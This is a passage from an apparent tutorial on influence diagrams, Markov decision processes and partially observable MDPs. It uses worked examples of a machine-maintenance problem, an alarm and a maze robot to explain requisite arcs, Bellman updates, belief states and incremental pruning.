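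The algorithm solves such a diagram by splitting it at each variable that appears in a guard. For the wildcatter, it splits on Test? into an ordinary problem with a test, worth 22.5 after the cost of the test, and an ordinary problem without one, worth 20. It solves each part by variable elimination and compares their values. In larger problems, many parts are identical, and merging them saves work.

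But the drawing is harder to read than an ordinary influence diagram, because it has two kinds of arrows, conditions written in logical notation, dotted groups and sometimes loops. Someone who learned the three arrow meanings of an ordinary diagram in five minutes would need a good deal longer to learn this notation. For the wildcatter with one test, I think nine dummy numbers are less trouble than a second set of arrows, though some clients may disagree.

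Each additional test strengthens the case for the sequential diagram, because the ordinary diagram's tables grow while the sequential one gains only a few nodes inside the dotted line.

A neater diagram does not make the problem smaller. If a wildcatter has ten yes-or-no tests, each of which can be positive, negative or unused, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible states of knowledge at the drilling decision. An exact solution has to cover every state that the best plan might reach. Bielza and colleagues judge sequential influence diagrams very efficient at representing problems with many tests, but expect exact solutions to be infeasible for such problems. The turbine case later gives computing times for wildcatter problems of this kind. Some rules also remain awkward to express in all of these languages, such as allowing a patient a risky treatment at most twice, and only with a control treatment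 before and after it.

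## A machine whose condition is visible: Markov decision processes

The wildcatter drills at most once. Other decision makers face the same choice repeatedly while the system they manage changes, partly because of what they do and partly by chance. A ski shop, for example, orders stock on the first of each month from September to February, and next month's stock depends on this month's order and on how many customers come. Zhang (1994), in *A Computational Theory of Decision Networks*, gives the shop as a classic case of a Markov decision process, or MDP. In an MDP the decision maker sees the present state before every choice and so never needs to remember the past, which can be proved from the graph alone.

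### The process and its diagram

A finite-horizon MDP runs for a fixed number of stages. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a probability distribution for the first state. Each stage t has a payoff table Rₜ(sₜ, aₜ), which gives the amount earned or lost for each combination of state and action. A transition table P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) gives the probabilities of the next state. At every stage the decision maker sees the state, picks an action and receives the payoff. The aim is to maximize the expected total payoff.

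The transition table leaves out everything that happened before stage t. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey first published in 1999, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) define this as the Markov assumption, under which knowing the present state makes the past irrelevant to predicting the future. They stress that the assumption is a property of the model, not of the system being modelled. If a machine that has broken down twice is more likely to break down again, a model with only the states "good" and "bad" violates the assumption. A model that also counts past breakdowns satisfies it, but has more states.

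Here is the diagram for three stages, with S for the state, A for the action and R for the payoff.

```
(  S1  ) ---------> (  S2  ) ---------> (  S3  )
   |  |              ^ |  |              ^ |  |
   |  v              | |  v              | |  v
   | [A1] -----------+ | [A2] -----------+ | [A3]
   |  |                |  |                |  |
   v  v                v  v                v  v
  < R1 >              < R2 >              < R3 >
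```

The drawing has three information arcs, one from each state to the action at the same stage. Under no forgetting, the decision maker also remembers the earlier states and actions. Showing this in full adds two arcs into A2 and four into A3. With two states and two actions, the policy table for A3 has 2⁵ = 32 rows and the three tables together have 42, so there are 2⁴² deterministic strategies, more than four trillion. Without the six extra arcs, the three tables have six rows in total and there are 64 strategies.

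### Which arcs a decision needs

The introduction used d-separation to drop a newspaper's copy of a radio forecast. The general test works as follows. Let a be a parent of the decision d, and write fa(d) for d together with all its parents, de(d) for everything downstream of d, and U for the set of value nodes. Lauritzen and Nilsson call the arc from a to d nonrequisite if

$$\big(U\cap \mathrm{de}(d)\big)\ \perp\ a\ \mid\ \mathrm{fa}(d)\setminus\{a\}$$

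The symbol ⊥ stands for d-separation. The condition means that someone who knows the decision and its other parents learns nothing from the parent a about any payoff the decision can affect. An arc that fails this test is requisite.

Deleting a nonrequisite arc does not lower the best achievable expected payoff. The variable a adds no information about the payoffs that d can affect. The other payoffs may depend on a, but the choice at d does not change them. The same alternative is therefore best for every value of a. Lauritzen and Nilsson prove that this holds whatever policies the decision maker follows elsewhere, and that an optimal strategy for the reduced diagram is also optimal for the original.

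With all the no-forgetting arcs in place, the only payoff downstream of the last decision in the MDP, A3, is R3, whose parents are S3 and A3. Every trail from an earlier node to R3 passes through S3 or A3 and leaves it along the arrow into R3, so two arrows do not meet head to head there. Since the decision maker knows both S3 and A3, they block every such trail. The four arcs into A3 from S1, A1, S2 and A2 are therefore nonrequisite. The arc from S3 is requisite because S3 has its own arrow to R3, with no node in between to block it.

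A2 can affect R2 and R3. With the four arcs gone, only the arrows from S2 and A2 into S3 connect the third stage to the rest of the diagram. Every trail from S1 or A1 to R3 has to use one of these arrows, so S2 or A2 blocks it. The same two nodes block every trail from S1 or A1 to R2. So the arcs from S1 and A1 to A2 are nonrequisite too.

The argument works for any number of stages. If every later decision uses only its own state, the later stages connect to the earlier ones only through Sₜ and Aₜ. The decision maker knows both, so nothing before Sₜ is requisite for Aₜ. With ten stages, the last policy table shrinks from 2¹⁹ rows to two.

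The order of the steps matters. If we test A2 while A3 still has its arc from S1, the trail S1 → A3 → R3 is open, so the arc from S1 to A2 counts as requisite. If the third action might depend on the first state, someone choosing the second action could have a reason to consider the first state too. That reason disappears once the third policy ignores S1. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) therefore repeats the test until no nonrequisite arc remains. Lauritzen and Nilsson show that this always ends in the same diagram, whichever nonrequisite arc we remove first.

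*Bayes-Ball* (2013) describes another way to work backwards, which replaces the last decision with its optimal policy. The decision becomes a deterministic function of its requisite observations, and the search then moves to the decision before it.

The maximum expected utility of an MDP is therefore the same under Hansen's convention, which leaves the no-forgetting arcs implied, and under Lauritzen and Nilsson's, which doesn't.

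Zhang uses the MDP to argue against drawing the no-forgetting arcs. Under a strict no-forgetting rule, an analyst must keep the six arcs even after proving them useless. Zhang therefore redefines an information arc to mean that a fact is available and the decision may depend on it. The analyst can then leave out an arc to record that a known fact doesn't matter.

The test finds every useless arc from a chance node that can be identified from the graph alone. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved this for all diagrams with no forgetting and for some with forgetting. If an arc from a chance node survives the repeated removals, then losing it would lower the maximum expected utility for some set of tables. In their simplest example, X is a coin toss and the payoff is 1 if the decision matches X. Seeing the coin raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1.

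The proof does not extend to remembered decisions. Suppose someone puts a key in one of two drawers in the morning, opens one drawer in the evening, and earns a reward for finding the key. The arc from the morning's choice to the evening's is requisite, but remembering the morning's choice does not increase the reward the person can earn, because they can decide in advance to use the left drawer both times.

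### Solving the machine from the last stage back

Suppose a machine is either good or bad at the start of each of three stages. The owner sees its condition, then either runs or repairs it. A repair costs 3, and the machine earns nothing while under repair.

| State and action | Payoff | Good next stage | Bad next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, run | 10 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Good, repair | −3 | 1 | 0 |
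| Bad, run | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad, repair | −3 | 1 | 0 |

Nothing in this problem stays hidden, so the formula for the maximum expected utility simply alternates sums over states with maxima over actions:

$$\mathrm{MEU}=\sum_{S_1}\max_{A_1}\sum_{S_2}\max_{A_2}\sum_{S_3}\max_{A_3}\ P(S_1)\,P(S_2\mid S_1,A_1)\,P(S_3\mid S_2,A_2)\,(R_1+R_2+R_3)$$

Variable elimination starts at the right. It relies on the rule that a table without a given variable can move outside the sum or the maximum over that variable. (For a maximum, the rule also needs any multiplier to be non-negative, which probabilities are.)

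**Action 3.** Only R3 contains A3, so the algorithm maximises that table alone. Running is better in both states because it earns 10 with a good machine and 2 with a bad one, while repairing costs 3 and no later stage would benefit from it. The resulting table, V₃, has V₃(good) = 10 and V₃(bad) = 2.

**State 3.** The algorithm averages over S3. The payoffs R1 and R2 don't involve S3, and the transition probabilities add up to 1, so the two payoffs move outside the sum unchanged:

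$$\sum_{S_3}P(S_3\mid S_2,A_2)\big(R_1+R_2+V_3(S_3)\big)=R_1+R_2+\sum_{S_3}P(S_3\mid S_2,A_2)\,V_3(S_3)$$

The new sum on the right is a table with one entry for each combination of S2 and A2. A good machine that runs at stage 2 is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 at stage 3. A bad machine that runs is worth 2, and any repaired machine is worth 10.

**Action 2.** The algorithm adds R2 to this table and keeps the larger number for each state. A good machine is worth 10 + 7.6 = 17.6 if it runs and −3 + 10 = 7 if the owner repairs it. For a bad machine the figures are 2 + 2 = 4 and −3 + 10 = 7. So V₂(good) = 17.6 and V₂(bad) = 7.

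Removing one state and then the action before it is the same calculation as one Bellman update, named after Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s:

$$V_t(s)=\max_{a}\Big[R_t(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big]$$

Boutilier and colleagues give an equation of this form, counting the stages from the end. The sum over s′ eliminates the next state, and the maximum eliminates the current action. The last stage has no next state, so the sum drops out. A second update gives the values at stage 1.

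| Stage | Machine | Running | Repairing | Better | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Good | 10 | −3 | Run | 10 |
| 3 | Bad | 2 | −3 | Run | 2 |
| 2 | Good | 10 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 17.6 | −3 + 10 = 7 | Run | 17.6 |
| 2 | Bad | 2 + 2 = 4 | −3 + 10 = 7 | Repair | 7 |
| 1 | Good | 10 + 0.7 × 17.6 + 0.3 × 7 = 24.42 | −3 + 17.6 = 14.6 | Run | 24.42 |
| 1 | Bad | 2 + 7 = 9 | −3 + 17.6 = 14.6 | Repair | 14.6 |

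The last sum, over S1, weights the two stage 1 values by the probabilities of the starting states. If nine machines in ten are good at the start, the maximum expected utility is 0.9 × 24.42 + 0.1 × 14.6 ≈ 23.44.

We can check the value of starting in the good state by listing the outcomes. With probability 0.49 the machine stays good throughout and earns 30. With probability 0.21 it is bad only at stage 3, and the total is 22. With probability 0.3 it is bad at stage 2, the owner repairs it, and the total is 10 − 3 + 10 = 17. The expected total is 24.42.

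The best strategy is to repair a bad machine at stages 1 and 2 and run it at stage 3. Repairing costs 5 in total, 3 for the repair and 2 in lost earnings from not running the bad machine. It is worthwhile when a good machine is worth at least 5 more than a bad one at the next stage. The difference is 10.6 at stage 2, 8 at stage 3 and zero after that.

As with the wildcatter's test, seeing the machine has value only where it can change the decision. It has no value at stage 3, because the owner runs the machine in either state, but it can change the decision at stage 2. Suppose the machine was good at stage 1 and ran. An owner who cannot see it at stage 2 does best to run it again, but there is a 0.3 probability that it is bad, in which case running it loses 7 − 4 = 3. Seeing the machine at stage 2 is therefore worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

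### Payoffs that add up

The calculation was short because the diagram has a separate value node, drawn as a diamond, for each stage. With a single value node, as in Howard and Matheson's original model, all three states and all three actions would have arrows into that node, and the machine's payoff table would need 64 entries, one for each combination of their values.

The graph then no longer shows that the past can be ignored. S1 has a direct arrow to the payoff, which nothing can block, so S1 is requisite for all three decisions. The payoffs haven't changed, though. Suppose the machine is good at stage 3. If it was also good and ran at the first two stages, the owner has earned 20 so far, and the total will be 30 after running and 17 after repairing. If the owner has earned only 7 so far, after one run and one repair, the totals are 17 and 4. Running is better by 13 either way. But an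 algorithm that has only the joint table must work through all 32 possible histories to find that the past doesn't matter.

In *Dynamic programming and influence diagrams*, Tatman and Shachter (1990) solved this problem by representing the sum in the graph. They introduced the super value node, a value node that adds or multiplies the values of its parents, which are other value nodes. For the machine, R1, R2 and R3 each have their own small table and feed into a super value node that adds them up. When the algorithm removes S3, it changes only the parts of the total that depend on S3.

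Their key result is that an algorithm can then detect when dynamic programming applies, that is, when a problem can be solved stage by stage with a value for each state. The analyst doesn't have to know that the problem is an MDP or write down a Bellman equation. The reduction in table size grows quickly with the number of stages. Each stage of the machine has four combinations of state and action, so with ten stages a joint payoff table has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, while ten separate tables have 40 in total.

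Zhang points out that the super value node joins the stages back together, so S3 no longer separates the last stage from the earlier ones. The trail S1 → R1 → total is open, so a d-separation test on the total counts S1 as requisite for A3. Tatman and Shachter's algorithm does find that the earlier states and actions make no difference, but the diagram doesn't show this. Zhang's remedy is to leave out the super value node and leave it understood that the value nodes add up, as in Hansen's diagrams.

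Separate payoffs also help outside MDPs. Zhang extends the wildcatter's problem with a third decision, how to sell the oil, which the wildcatter makes knowing the quantity produced and the state of the market. If the diagram has separate value nodes for the cost of the test, the cost of drilling, the cost of selling and the revenue from the oil, the graph shows that the test decision, the test result and the drilling decision are all nonrequisite for the sale, given the amount of oil produced. A graph with a single payoff cannot rule out that the seismic test matters for the sale.

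The backward calculation described so far requires the payoffs to add up. If the owner of the machine is averse to risk and values the total through a curved utility function, the utility of the total is not the sum of the utilities of the parts. In some of these cases, the utility can still be separated by stage as a product. Boutilier and colleagues count both sums and products as common ways of combining payoffs over time. Suppose the owner's utility for a total x is −e^(−x/10). An exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each stage contributes one factor, and the backward calculation multiplies instead of adding. The best strategy for the machine stays the same, but the owner now values a good machine at stage 1 at a certain 22.78, compared with 24.42 for the risk-neutral owner. If the owner only wants the total to reach 20, the utility can't be separated by stage as a sum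 or a product, and the running total has to become part of the state.

Tatman and Shachter also claim that influence diagrams have an advantage for decision processes with a non-standard structure. Suppose that a customer pays the machine's owner a bonus of 40 if the machine is good at both the first and the third stage. The bonus adds one diamond to the diagram, with arrows from S1 and S3. By the d-separation test, S1 is then requisite for A2 along with S2, while A1 is still nonrequisite for A2 and S3 is still the only requisite observation for A3.

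The best decision at stage 2 depends on S1. If the machine is good at stage 2 but was bad at stage 1, the bonus is out of reach and the owner should run it, as before. If it was good at both stages, running it is worth 17.6 + 0.7 × 40 = 45.6 and repairing it is worth 7 + 40 = 47, so the owner should repair it even though it is good, to make sure that it passes at stage 3. In the standard MDP format, the analyst would have to notice this dependence and then double the number of states, so that each state also records whether the machine was good at stage 1. Boutilier and colleagues describe the same remedy for deadlines, where adding the clock time to the state makes the payoffs separable again but makes the model larger and more cumbersome.

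### A process with no last stage

The owner ran a bad machine at stage 3 only because no stage 4 followed. In a finite-horizon MDP, the best action usually depends on the time left as well as the state. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of an office robot that can fetch and deliver mail or coffee. It earns 1 for each stage after the mail is delivered, or 3 for each stage after the coffee is delivered. Delivering the mail always succeeds, but each attempt to deliver the coffee succeeds with probability 0.3. With two actions left, the robot should fetch the mail, which has an expected reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for the coffee. With three actions left, it should fetch the coffee, because it can try the delivery twice. The expected reward is then 2.43 for the coffee and 2 for the mail.

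Many processes have no natural last stage, and the total payoff can then grow without limit. The usual solution is to discount, multiplying a payoff t stages away by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. Discounting suits money that could earn interest, and it suits a process that may stop at any time, because γ can be the probability that the process continues for another stage.

Ronald Howard showed in 1960 that a discounted MDP without end always has an optimal strategy that uses the same policy at every stage. The reason is that infinitely many stages remain at every point, so the owner of a bad machine faces the same problem today as in a year's time. The value of a state no longer depends on the stage, and the Bellman equation has the same unknown function on both sides:

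$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

For the machine with γ = 0.9, suppose the owner always runs it when good and repairs it when bad. Then V(good) = 10 + 0.9 × (0.7 × V(good) + 0.3 × V(bad)) and V(bad) = −3 + 0.9 × V(good), which give 72.4 for a good machine and 62.1 for a bad one. Running a bad machine for one stage and then returning to the policy would give 2 + 0.9 × 62.1 = 57.9, and repairing a good one would give 62.1. Neither change improves on the policy, so the policy is optimal. Without discounting, one can compare strategies by their average payoff per stage. Under this policy the machine is good in 10 of every 13 stages in the long run, and the average payoff is (10 × 10 − 3 × 3) / 13 = 7.

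An influence diagram cannot represent this problem directly, because a diagram has a finite number of nodes. A long diagram can approximate the problem. A discounted version with 50 stages has 150 nodes, and its value for a good machine is less than 0.4 below the true 72.4. But its best strategy has a separate policy for each stage and still runs a bad machine at the end.

The graph also doesn't show whether every stage has the same transition and payoff tables, and Howard's argument applies only if they do. The diagram for an ageing machine, whose chance of breaking down rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and then 0.5, looks exactly like the one above. This generality is useful for finite problems, because the d-separation proof and variable elimination both work when the stages differ. But the diagram has separate tables for each stage, even when they are identical. Ten stages of the machine have nine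 transition tables with eight entries each and ten payoff tables with four, 112 numbers in total, while a single copy of each table has only 12.

Boutilier and colleagues similarly observed in 1999 that decision analysts crafted influence diagrams by hand for particular problems, and usually modelled a finite horizon by drawing every stage. They added that analysts rarely used the diagrams as a general description of a system that behaves the same way at all times. The 1999 survey describes such a system with two-stage templates, explained in the office robot's case, so that one description covers every stage. Lauritzen and Nilsson's limited-memory diagrams, the subject of the pig breeder's case, also have a dynamic version. According to van Gerven and Díez, it can represent Markov decision problems with a finite or infinite horizon.

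## A robot that does not know where it is: partially observable processes

The owner of the machine could look at it before every choice, but many decision makers have only indirect evidence of the state. For example, a robot in a maze of 23 cells may be able to sense only whether there is a wall on each of its four sides. Several cells have walls in the same places, so the robot can rarely locate itself from a single reading, but a series of moves and readings can narrow down its location. A Markov decision process with a hidden state is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. When the state is hidden, past actions and observations again help in choosing the next action, and ordinary variable elimination fails after a handful of stages.

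### The process and its diagram

A finite-horizon POMDP has the states, actions, payoffs and transition probabilities of an MDP, plus a set of observations. An observation table P(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ₋₁) gives the probability of each observation given the current hidden state and the previous action. At every stage the decision maker receives an observation, picks an action and earns a payoff that depends on the action and the hidden state. The payoff counts towards the total, but the decision maker doesn't see it at the time, since a visible payoff would be another observation.

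Here are three stages, where O is the observation. The drawing leaves out the arrows from each action to the next observation because the examples below don't need them.

```
(  S1  ) ---------> (  S2  ) ---------> (  S3  )
   |  |              ^ |  |              ^ |  |
   |  v              | |  v              | |  v
   | (O1)            | | (O2)            | | (O3)
   |  |              | |  |              | |  |
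   |  v              | |  v              | |  v
   | [A1] -----------+ | [A2] -----------+ | [A3]
   |  |                |  |                |  |
   v  v                v  v                v  v
  < R1 >              < R2 >              < R3 >
```

The diagram differs from the MDP's only in its row of observations. Each action has an information arc from a noisy observation of the state instead of from the state itself. If the observations are always accurate, the process is an ordinary MDP.

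### Why no observation can be dropped

In the MDP, d-separation showed that everything before the present state was useless, but here the same test shows that past observations and actions are requisite. Under no forgetting, the parents of A3 are O1, A1, O2, A2 and O3. The only payoff downstream of A3 is R3, whose parents are S3 and A3. On the trail O1 ← S1 → S2 → S3 → R3, S1 is a common cause and S2 and S3 are links in a chain, so knowing any one of them would block the trail. The decision maker knows none of them, so the trail is open. The trail A1 → S2 → S3 → R3 is open for the same reason, and so are the trails to R3 from O2, A2 and O3. All five arcs into A3 are therefore requisite. The arcs from O1 and A1 to A2 are requisite too, because O1 and A1 both have open trails through S2 to R2.

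With two possible observations and two actions, the three policy tables keep all 42 rows, whereas the test cut them to six for the visible machine. The remembered actions are redundant in one sense, since someone who follows a fixed strategy and remembers every observation can work out what they did. But even without the actions, the tables would need a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of stages.

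Yuan, Wu and Hansen (2012), in *Solving Multistage Influence Diagrams using Branch-and-Bound Search*, call this growth the main reason diagrams with many stages are so hard to solve. In their tests on small mazes with noisy sensors, the join tree method, an efficient form of variable elimination that works on clusters of variables, solved three stages in under a second but ran out of memory at four stages on a computer with three gigabytes.

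Their own method searches the tree of possible histories and skips any action that cannot be the best. To find these actions, it adds information arcs from the robot's location to each decision. The history then becomes nonrequisite, which turns the problem into an easy MDP. The value of that MDP is an upper bound because extra information never lowers the maximum expected utility. The search solved four stages in about a minute, while a search without bounds took more than 45 minutes. It solved five stages in 18 to 33 minutes, and it reached seven when the researchers made the sensors exact and the movements more predictable, because many histories then had probability zero. In the original mazes, the best strategy grew about sixteenfold with each stage, reaching 3.2 million nodes at five stages.

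*Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations*, by Boutilier and Poole, contrasts methods for influence diagrams, which usually give each decision a row for every possible history, with methods for POMDPs, which compress the history into a belief state. The belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden state given everything observed and done so far. The number of histories is finite but grows with every stage. A belief state always has the same number of entries, but there are infinitely many possible belief states.

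### A machine with an alarm

Suppose the owner can no longer see whether the machine is good or bad. The machine starts good, with the same payoffs and transition probabilities as before, and the owner learns what it has earned only after stage 3. At the start of each stage, an alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if the machine is bad and 0.05 if it is good.

With two states, a belief is a single number, the probability b that the machine is bad. At stage 1 the owner knows that the machine is good, so b = 0 whatever the alarm does. If the owner runs it, it is bad at stage 2 with probability 0.3. The owner then uses Bayes' theorem to update this probability based on the alarm.

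| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.305 |
| Silence | 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.695 |

After an alarm, the probability of a bad machine is 0.27 / 0.305, or about 0.885. After silence, it is 0.03 / 0.695, or about 0.043.

The general rule has the same two steps. First it moves the old belief b forward through the transition table, then it weights each new state by how likely that state makes the observation:

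$$b'(s')=\frac{P(o\mid s',a)\,\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o\mid b,a)}$$

The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all new states s′, which is the probability of the observation. Running the machine changes the probability that it is bad from b to 0.3 + 0.7b, before accounting for the alarm, and repairing it changes the probability to 0.

The owner can compute the new belief from just the old belief, the action and the new observation, so the earlier history can be forgotten. This loses no useful information, because future states, observations and payoffs depend on the past only through the present state, and the belief already contains everything the past reveals about that state. The same action is therefore optimal after any two histories that lead to the same belief. Before the third action, there are sixteen possible histories of two actions and two alarm readings, but they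 lead to only seven beliefs. Eight of the histories include a repair at stage 2, and these all lead to the same belief because the machine is certainly good after a repair, whatever happened earlier.

A given starting belief can lead to only finitely many later beliefs. *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification* (2013) describes the obvious algorithm, which picks an action for each reachable belief. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of stages, so it is workable for the machine but not for long problems.

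### The value of a belief

The owner can always calculate the belief, so the belief works like a visible state. The POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the Bellman equation applies to it:

$$V_t(b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a)+\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V_{t+1}(b')\Big]$$

Here b′ is the updated belief after action a and observation o.

At stage 3, running the machine is worth 10(1 − b) + 2b = 10 − 8b, which is never less than 2. Repairing costs 3, so the owner always runs the machine.

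At stage 2, running earns 10 − 8b at once. The machine will then be bad at stage 3 with probability 0.3 + 0.7b, so stage 3 is worth 10 − 8(0.3 + 0.7b) = 7.6 − 5.6b on average. The total is 17.6 − 13.6b. Repairing is worth −3 + 10 = 7 whatever the belief, so

$$V_2(b)=\max\,(17.6-13.6\,b,\ \ 7)$$

The two options are equally good at b ≈ 0.78. After an alarm, running is worth only 5.56, so the owner repairs the machine. After silence, running is worth 17.01, so the owner runs it.

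At stage 1 the best action is to run the machine, which is worth 10 + 0.305 × 7 + 0.695 × 17.01 = 23.96. An owner without an alarm runs the machine again at stage 2, as before, which is then worth 17.6 − 13.6 × 0.3 = 13.52.

| What the owner can see | Maximum expected utility from a good start |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.52 |
| The alarm | 23.96 |
| The machine itself | 24.42 |

The alarm is worth 0.44, about half of what seeing the machine is worth. The alarm's errors account for the other 0.46. With probability 0.03 the machine is bad and the alarm stays silent, and running the machine then loses 3, an expected loss of 0.09. With probability 0.035 the alarm sounds for a good machine, and the needless repair costs 17.6 − 7 = 10.6, an expected loss of 0.37. So halving the rate of false alarms would help the owner more than catching every failure.

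### Value functions made of straight lines

There are infinitely many beliefs, so a program cannot compute V for each one and store the results in a table. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) solved this problem in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, using machine maintenance as their example. They proved that with finitely many stages left, the value function consists of finitely many linear pieces. For the machine, V₂ has two pieces, the sloping line 17.6 − 13.6b and the flat line at 7.

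To see why this holds in general, consider a conditional plan, which prescribes an action now and, for each possible next observation, a plan for the remaining stages. Write α(s) for the expected total of the plan if the hidden state is s, and α_o for the later plan that follows observation o. Then

$$\alpha(s)=R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\sum_{o}P(s'\mid s,a)\,P(o\mid s',a)\,\alpha_o(s')$$

Someone with belief b expects the plan to yield Σ b(s) α(s), which is a linear function of b. The belief update includes a division, but the division cancels out here, because the Bellman equation multiplies each updated belief's value by the same probability P(o | b, a). There are finitely many plans, and the best achievable value at any belief is the value of the best plan for it:

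$$V_t(b)=\max_{\alpha}\ \sum_s b(s)\,\alpha(s)$$

There are two possible actions at stage 1. After either one, a plan specifies whether to run or repair the machine if there is an alarm, and whether to run or repair it if there is silence. This gives eight plans, all of which run the machine at stage 3.

| Stage 1 | Stage 2 after an alarm | Stage 2 after silence | Value if good | Value if bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
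| Run | Repair | Run | 23.96 | 8.70 |
| Run | Run | Run | 23.52 | 6.00 |
| Run | Repair | Repair | 17.00 | 9.00 |
| Run | Run | Repair | 16.56 | 6.30 |
| Repair | Run | Run | 14.60 | 14.60 |
| Repair | Repair | Run | 14.07 | 14.07 |
| Repair | Run | Repair | 4.53 | 4.53 |
| Repair | Repair | Repair | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The last two columns contain everything a program needs to know about a plan. For five of the plans, some other plan is better in both columns, so they can be dropped. The plan with values 17 and 9 is harder to judge, because no single plan beats it in both columns. To test such a plan γ′, a linear program looks for the belief at which it compares best with the others:

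$$\max_{b,\ \varepsilon}\ \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s b(s)\,\big(\gamma'(s)-\gamma(s)\big)\ge\varepsilon\ \ \text{for every other plan }\gamma,\qquad \sum_s b(s)=1,\quad b\ge 0$$

If the largest ε is zero or less, the plan is never better than the best alternative and the program can delete it. For the plan in question, ε is −2.5, reached at b ≈ 0.61. Even there, both running with attention to the alarm and repairing at once are better by 2.5. Two of the eight plans survive this pruning, so

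$$V_1(b)=\max\,(23.96-15.26\,b,\ \ 14.6)$$

This also covers an owner who starts with doubts about the machine. If it is bad with probability above about 0.61, the owner should repair it straight away.

Each of these value functions is a maximum of linear functions, so it is piecewise-linear and its graph bends upwards. Smallwood and Sondik call this shape convex, the usual term, but Hansen calls it "concave". An observation replaces one belief with several that average out to it. The average of a convex function over several beliefs is never below its value at the average belief, so a free observation never lowers the expected value. Before the alarm or silence at stage 2, the owner's belief is 0.3, where V₂ is 13.52. Afterwards, the average of V₂ is 0.305 × 7 + 0.695 × 17.01 = 13.96, so the alarm is worth 0.44.

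### Pruning one observation at a time

The number of plans is the main difficulty. If n plans survive at one stage, the stage before it has |A| × n^|O| candidates, where |A| is the number of actions and |O| the number of observations, because each observation can lead to any of the n plans. For the machine this is only 2 × 2² = 8. The robot in the maze has 4 actions and 13 observations, so four plans at the last stage give 4 × 4¹³ candidates at the stage before, or about 268 million.

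Incremental pruning avoids listing all the candidates. Cassandra, Littman and Zhang (2013, first published in 1997) analysed and improved the method in *Incremental Pruning*. For each action, the algorithm makes a set of functions for each observation, which hold that observation's share of the future value. It adds every function in the first observation's set to every function in the second's, then prunes the result. It combines this with the third observation's set in the same way, prunes again, and continues until it has included every observation. This gives the same answer as pruning once at the end, because a partial sum that is never the best cannot become part of a best total.

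The authors also proved that each pruned set is at least as large as either of the two sets that went into it. The pruned intermediate sets therefore never outgrow the final one, and the algorithm doesn't have to store a huge list and then discard most of it. They found that the method solved problems that the previous best algorithm, witness, could not solve in a reasonable time. *A corrected and improved computational scheme* (1991) had corrected Smallwood and Sondik's original algorithm and provided a more efficient version.

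No pruning method can help when most of the plans are needed. Without pruning, the number of plans for t stages is

$$|A|^{\,(|O|^{t}-1)/(|O|-1)}$$

This gives 2, 8 and 128 plans for the machine with one, two and three stages. For the maze, it gives 4, 268 million and 4¹⁸³, a number with 111 digits. The exponent itself grows exponentially, and Hansen notes that in the worst case the number of linear functions that survive pruning also grows doubly exponentially with the number of stages. Solving finite-horizon POMDPs exactly is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm that is fast on all of them is very unlikely to exist. One usually finds out how far a given problem is from the worst case by running the algorithm.

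### Ten moves in the maze

Nilsson and Höhle devised the maze in 2001 to test limited-memory diagrams, in which a decision may depend only on the latest observation. Hansen used it to compare ordinary variable elimination with incremental pruning.

One of the 23 cells is the goal. The robot starts in one of the other cells, chosen at random, and makes ten moves. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.89, fails with probability 0.089, goes sideways with probability 0.02 and goes backwards with probability 0.001. If a move would hit a wall, the robot stays where it is. If the robot reaches the goal, it stays there and knows that it has arrived. The wall sensors are exact. The payoff is 1 if the robot is at the goal after the last stage and 0 otherwise, so the maximum expected utility is the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal.

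With 13 possible observations and 4 actions at each stage, there are 52¹⁰ histories, about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. Ordinary elimination has to remove all the hidden positions first, which produces a table with an entry for every history. At eight bytes an entry, the table would take more than a million terabytes. After many hours of computing, the algorithm had not even solved the last stage.

Incremental pruning found an optimal strategy in less than a second. The last stage, which ordinary elimination could not solve, was the easiest because it needed only four linear functions, one for each direction. Each function is a list of 23 numbers, one for each cell. All ten stages together needed 123 functions, or 2,829 numbers, and only 45 of the functions matter for a robot that starts in a random cell.

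The two methods solve the last stage so differently because elimination finds an action for each of some 10¹⁶ possible pasts, while pruning finds an action for each belief about the present. A robot that believes it is just below the goal should go up, whichever past led to that belief.

The maze example is favourable because few plans are worth considering, the payoff comes only at the end, and exact sensors make many beliefs quite certain.

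### Removing the decisions first

Ordinary elimination fails in the maze because of the order in which it has to remove the variables. Maximising over a decision picks the best action for each row of a table, and the decision maker can follow the result only if they know which row they are in. They don't know this if the table still contains a hidden variable, which is why the wildcatter's problem had only one valid order, with oil first.

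Hansen's generalised variable elimination lifts this restriction by allowing a table to hold sets of linear functions. Let h stand for the observed variables and earlier decisions in the table, and u for its hidden variables. The value for history h and belief b is

$$\psi(h,b)=\max_{\gamma\in\Gamma_h}\ \sum_u b(u)\,\gamma(u)$$

where Γ_h is the set of functions for that history. If there are no hidden variables left, each set shrinks to a single number and the table is an ordinary one. If h is empty, the table is a POMDP value function. Other tables depend partly on history and partly on belief.

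The three kinds of variable each need their own operation:

- To remove a decision, the algorithm pools the sets for its alternatives and prunes the result.
- An observed chance variable calls for a sum over its states. The algorithm adds the functions for different states in every combination, as in incremental pruning.
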